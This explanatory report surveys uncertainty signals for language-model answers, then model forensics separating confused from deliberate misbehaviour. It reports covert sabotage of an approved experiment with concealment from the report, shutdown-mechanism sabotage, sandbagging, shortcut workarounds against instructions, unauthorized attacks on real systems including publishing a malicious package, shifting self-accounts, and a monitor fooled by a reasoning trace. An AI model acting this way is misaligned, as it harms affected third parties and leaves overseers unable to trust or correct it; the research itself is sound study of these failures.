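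Longer outputs are more likely to contain an error. If each claim in a report independently has a 5% chance of being false, a report with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 100 claims has a more than 99% chance. A grader that marks a report wrong for any error would fail nearly all reports of 100 claims. A useful signal would have to identify which claims are false, and a high AUROC on short questions is weak evidence that it can.

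### Two answers with stated confidence

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute with reasoning models, because every sample includes a full reasoning trace. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested how many samples are worth generating. They used three open models and 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Their combined score is the average of the share of samples that give the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those samples. The table shows the AUROC of the combined score and of each part.

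| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score did better than eight samples with either signal alone. Six further samples then brought only a modest gain.

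Two answers either agree or differ, so agreement alone can't rank the many questions on which they agree, but stated confidence can. If two answers agree with an average confidence of 90%, the combined score is 0.95, and at 70% it is 0.85. If they differ, at most one is right, and Del and colleagues pick one at random, so the chosen answer has at most an even chance of being right. The combined score is then only 0.70, even at 90% confidence.

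Del and colleagues conclude that combining the signals helps most in mathematics, but much of that result comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems. Replacing one stated confidence with the combined score from two samples raised the AUROC by 0.231 on AIME and by 0.068 and 0.090 on the other two mathematics sets. The average gain on those two sets is close to the 0.064 gain in the other subjects.

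### Adding other models: total uncertainty

Neither more samples nor stated confidence will necessarily expose an error that a model makes confidently every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of similar models from other companies. They define three quantities:

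- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own answers.
- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose two answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, and the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" have a similarity of 0.2. If a model always answers Sydney, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If the comparison models always answer Canberra, both the epistemic and the total uncertainty are 0.8. But if they also always answer Sydney, all three values are 0 and don't reveal the error.

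Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets. They measured total uncertainty from two answers per model and the aleatoric part from ten answers by one model, so both measures used ten samples. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every dataset, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were small on questions with many acceptable answers, because models can answer these differently without being wrong.

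These figures overstate the practical benefit. If a user rejected the 20% of HotpotQA answers with the highest total uncertainty, 69.2% of the rest were right, compared with 66.2% using the aleatoric part alone. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the figure fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. This may be partly because models that learned the same misconception would agree on it.

In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using comparison models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing them. The choice matters because different comparison models produce different scores for the same model under test. Total uncertainty may predict errors well, but it measures how unusual a model's answers are rather than the model's own uncertainty.

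### The case against combining signals

Althoubi compared plain majority votes over eight answers with weighted votes, in which more confident answers count for more. The tests covered 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five datasets. After correction for the number of tests, weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any combination. Even without the correction, only five combinations reached p < 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

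The weighted and unweighted votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME. It therefore adds very little, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since gains this small are easy to miss in datasets of this size.

Althoubi also used MATH-500 to fit a formula that combines six signals, and compared its AUROC with that of agreement alone. The formula's AUROC was 0.0118 higher across all five datasets, but fell by 0.0003 relative to agreement alone on the four datasets not used for fitting. This is compatible with the better results of Pawar and colleagues, because they trained and tested their classifiers on the same dataset. Users without labeled examples from their own task should expect less improvement from combining signals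 than Pawar and colleagues found.

Such formulas transfer poorly partly because a signal can change direction. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the formula gave the log-probability of the answer a weight of +0.129, so a more probable answer counted as more likely to be right. With reasoning on, the weight was −0.176, and a more probable answer counted as more likely to be wrong. Althoubi suggests that after a long reasoning trace, this probability reflects how firmly the reasoning has settled on an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

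The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. The formula also includes agreement and four other signals, so a negative weight reflects what the probability adds to them, and the probability might still predict correctness on its own. Qwen3-32B had negative weights in both modes, so it showed no reversal. But another signal supports the general point. Within a single model, the AUROC of the answer tokens' entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across datasets.

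A formula fitted on one model family can also be poorly calibrated on another. When Althoubi fitted a formula on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3, its expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted on Olmo 3. A rule such as "accept anything above 80%" would need a new threshold for each family.

### Good rankings that change no decision

A signal can rank answers perfectly and still leave a vote unchanged. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital eight times:

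| Answer | Votes | Confidence in each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Canberra | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Sydney still wins both the plain and the weighted vote. Canberra would win the weighted vote only if the confidence in Sydney fell below 0.54.

A signal that mainly reflects how hard a question is has even less effect on a vote, because it gives all eight answers to that question about the same weight, though it may separate easy questions from hard ones very well. This is also why the results of Del and colleagues don't conflict with Althoubi's. Their combined score ranks answers to different questions, which helps someone decide which ones to check by hand, while a weighted vote chooses between answers to the same question. In the example, taking the single most confident answer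 would have given Canberra, but Althoubi tested only weighted votes, not methods that select or discard answers by confidence.

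## Can the signals separate confusion from deliberate misbehaviour?

Most of the tests so far measure whether a signal can predict a wrong answer. After a harmful action, people already know something went wrong and need to find out why. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay from 2026, points out that the agent may only have been trying to make a program faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. An agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

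Such cases also occur outside artificial tests. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Whoever classifies an incident as deliberate has to rule out confusion first.

### Mistakes and misalignment

Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics, or sometimes "model incrimination". Its central distinction is between harmful actions that are mistakes, where the model did not realise it was causing harm, and those that are misalignment, where it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

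In *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, Young (2025) distinguishes a deceptive model, whose behavior hides its true goals, from a confused model, whose goal differs from the one people intended. Young notes that the two often look the same from outside but need different remedies. This sense of "confusion" is broader than misreading a task, because a model could have an unintended goal and still understand what the user wants.

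### Two conflicting instructions about shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 and some other models sabotaged a mechanism that would shut them down while they were solving mathematics problems. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested another explanation, that the models did not know which of two instructions had priority.

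Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini 2.5 Pro to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. They counted a run as compliant only if the model made the request immediately, so even a brief look at the files first counted as a failure.

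| Version of the task | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a threat to wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

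Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

The reasoning traces fit this explanation. In the runs that failed despite the warning, Gemini wrote that it had to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the traces also expressed doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. That figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show whether such doubts were less common when the model complied.

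The last two rows are the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model with one should have resisted deletion even after its work was done. They are weaker evidence that the model misunderstood anything. One commenter on the post argued that a model may see that avoiding shutdown helps with its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Another thought the original warning was clear enough, arguing that someone told to take a quiz and to let a visitor take their pen wouldn't hide the pen.

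Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their version of the task. They conclude that behavior in this environment depends too much on wording to show whether the model has a mild preference for survival. They see this behavior more as evidence of a risk of accidents than as evidence of a model with its own agenda.

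### A rule that DeepSeek R1 took as an instruction

In a 2026 post on model forensics, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in DeepSeek R1. They used an arithmetic test that came with a page of documentation. Under one rule on the page, a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be trained further to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sometimes underperformed, which is consistent with trying to get deployed.

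Judging by its reasoning, though, R1 often took the rule as an instruction to score badly. The prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so a low score could look like what the user was asking for.

The researchers tested this by making the situation clearer without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they added a note that the developers had removed the rule from the page because models were not supposed to see it, although it still applied. A model underperforming in order to be deployed would still have had the same reason to do so. In another version, they removed the opening sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the rule as a comment for developers that models should ignore. The second version is weaker evidence, because telling a model to ignore the rule comes close to telling it not to underperform.

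### The dispute over o3

Both changes also stopped o3 from underperforming, and the post concluded that unclear instructions fully explained both models' behavior. Bronson Schoen disagreed in the comments. Schoen co-wrote *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which had studied o3 in a similar environment.

Schoen's main evidence came from changing what would happen to a model that scored too well. In the earlier study, o3 underperformed when the consequence concerned its deployment or the removal of its knowledge, but not with other consequences. A co-author of the post replied that confusion could produce the same pattern, because only a rule about deployment conflicts with a prompt that asks whether the model can be deployed. The co-author suggested removing that part of the prompt and varying the consequences again.

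Schoen already had results from such a test, with 200 samples per condition. Without the sentence about deployment, o3 still underperformed significantly under many of the prompts when the consequence was losing deployment or knowledge, but not with the control consequences. The post's author accepted that this answered the objection, and had already called the post's concluding sentence an oversight. The author's softened claim was that confusion is consistent with o3's behavior in their own environment, but the evidence is "far from conclusive".

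Schoen and the post's author still disagree about what it means when a change to the prompt makes bad behavior disappear. Schoen argues that some combination of changes can almost always do this, so it is poor evidence of confusion. The post's author answers that the changes targeted confusion specifically, and that the team developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. Schoen's results make it unlikely that the conflict between the prompt and the rule is the whole explanation, but they don't establish how much of the behavior came from wanting to be deployed. The 2025 study claimed only that this was part of the cause.

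### What the usual signals would show

The accounts of these cases mainly report how often a behavior occurred and what the models wrote, but we can still work out what the usual signals of uncertainty would probably have shown.

If R1 took the rule as an instruction, giving a wrong answer was part of the task. It could choose that answer with high probability in every run, so token entropy and disagreement between runs might not reveal the misreading. If asked how likely its answer was to be right, R1 might report a low probability. But a model that underperformed to get deployed could report the same probability, since it would also have chosen a wrong answer deliberately.

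A model that knows what it is doing can also look uncertain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI company whose staff had approved an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros so that the training run would appear normal but have no real effect. While writing its report, it considered whether to mention the zeros and decided not to. A program that counts signs of hesitation might flag this passage, although the model was deciding whether to disclose its action and showed no doubt about what it had done.

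Gemini sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 of 20 runs, intervened openly in eight and complied in one. Dividing the runs into covert sabotage and everything else gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, about the maximum for two outcomes. In the shutdown experiment, where conflicting instructions seem to explain most of the behavior, the 84% compliance rate after a warning gives an entropy of 0.44 nats. Disagreement between runs was therefore greater in the case that looks more deliberate. Two cases from different experiments can't establish a general pattern, but they show that high disagreement need not mean confusion. As with wrong answers, the amount of variation between runs can't establish whether a model is pursuing a goal.

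Even the Gemini case is complicated, because in 12 of the 20 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, so it may not have believed that the sabotage would harm anyone. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. In the run described above, the model did not mention a test.

### How investigators look for a cause

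*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, studies six simulated tasks. Investigators first read the reasoning trace for possible explanations, which may be incomplete or wrong, then change the situation to test them. Because nobody knows for certain why a model acted as it did, the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

In one example from their post, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. A legal document revealed that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed concerns about this in the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the document's contents with something harmless.

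The researchers then removed possible reasons one at a time. Removing the ethical content reduced the disclosure rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as for any other single change. Removing several reasons together reduced it to about 3%. The model disclosed its concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator, which suggests that it was partly protecting people with a financial stake. The model gave many reasons at once, and the one it mentioned most often did not have the largest effect.

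Testing one feature at a time can miss some causes. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but lowered disclosure from 19% to 3% after the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute more systematically varies 12 features of a situation independently, across many combinations, and estimates how much each one affects unsanctioned behavior. Six of the features are "strategic", chosen to test theories about why an AI system might become misaligned.

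### Shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking

The essay on warning shots also describes a case between a plain mistake and clear misalignment. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change to the project's history. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, and these blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

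The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. It took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation from the outside, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which we would expect it to do sometimes if it believed that it was not supposed to fix them.

The second test has a weakness, because a model may judge its own action differently from someone else's. In another task studied by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking called reading a file with a secret number legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when shown the same kind of run from the outside. Its outside view of the coding task may therefore differ from what it thought while working. The test with fewer errors doesn't have this problem, so the two together make a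 reasonable case for what the essay calls laziness.

Choosing a shortcut on purpose is still not misalignment as defined above, because the model may have thought the user wouldn't mind. The investigators reasoned that a model would try to hide its shortcut if it knew the user would mind, so they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected it to choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors, but they never saw this.

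The result is hard to interpret because the model may have suspected a test, failed to see that a narrow review would help it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The essay concludes that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that this could easily be wrong. Measuring disagreement between runs would not have helped either, because the 13% rate gives an entropy of 0.39, close to the 0.44 in the shutdown experiment, even though the likely explanations differ.

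### When a stated belief doesn't explain the action

A false belief can seem to fully explain a model's behaviour until someone tests that explanation. In 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its first report, in July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted under a "false belief" and treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation of three of the four incidents it had found by then, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed because it had relied too much on the models' own statements.

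In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident individually to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its steps. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model could ignore the question. But the original also described 72% of the evidence as part of a simulation.

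Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took unauthorized actions about 45% of the time in both cases. If it had acted this way mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

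Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company's website but assumed this was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the site 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when Anthropic added evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user lowered it to zero. The model seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission, but Anthropic still calls its behaviour reckless because it almost never asked.

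Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. Anthropic describes it as misaligned because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue what it was doing, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Separating the two by what a model "knew" works poorly when the model's conclusions depend on what it is already doing.

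### Could a model feign confusion?

A model might also pretend to have misunderstood. The essay on warning shots predicts that a capable misaligned model will misbehave where an innocent explanation is available. None of the cases above establishes that a model feigned confusion, but some of the evidence makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

Mythos 5's account of its situation depended partly on its audience. When Anthropic paused the incident and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Anthropic points out that the contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. A measure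 of disagreement would count them as uncertainty, although the model may have been defending a decision it had already made.

Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with its natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 steps, and at 19% of them the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

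Schoen thinks models often talk themselves into believing that the user wanted the bad behavior, and that investigators are too ready to accept confusion as an excuse. Schoen also reported that o3, when asked to grade its own transcripts, concluded that nobody would believe it had merely been confused. The post's author replied that a model reading a transcript afterwards may interpret it differently from the model that acted. A model could also talk itself into a convenient reading without pretending.

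The most common test for confusion is to clarify the instructions and see whether the bad behavior stops, but this can't rule out deliberate misbehavior. The behavior could stop because the model is no longer confused or because it can no longer use the unclear instructions as an excuse. Another experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking is also ambiguous. The model had been copying answers from a practice set into a prompt it was supposed to improve, and it stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The essay takes this as a sign of poor judgment, but keeping this record could also deter a model that was cheating deliberately.

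Changing what the model gains while leaving the ambiguity in place may be more informative. Confusion about wording should not depend on how much work a shortcut saves or on whether a high score would keep the model from being deployed. The tests with fewer errors and with different consequences both do this. The method isn't foolproof, because a different consequence can also change what a model thinks the user wants.

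A false explanation can mislead an overseer whether or not the model believes it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning trace led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the trace and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about half.
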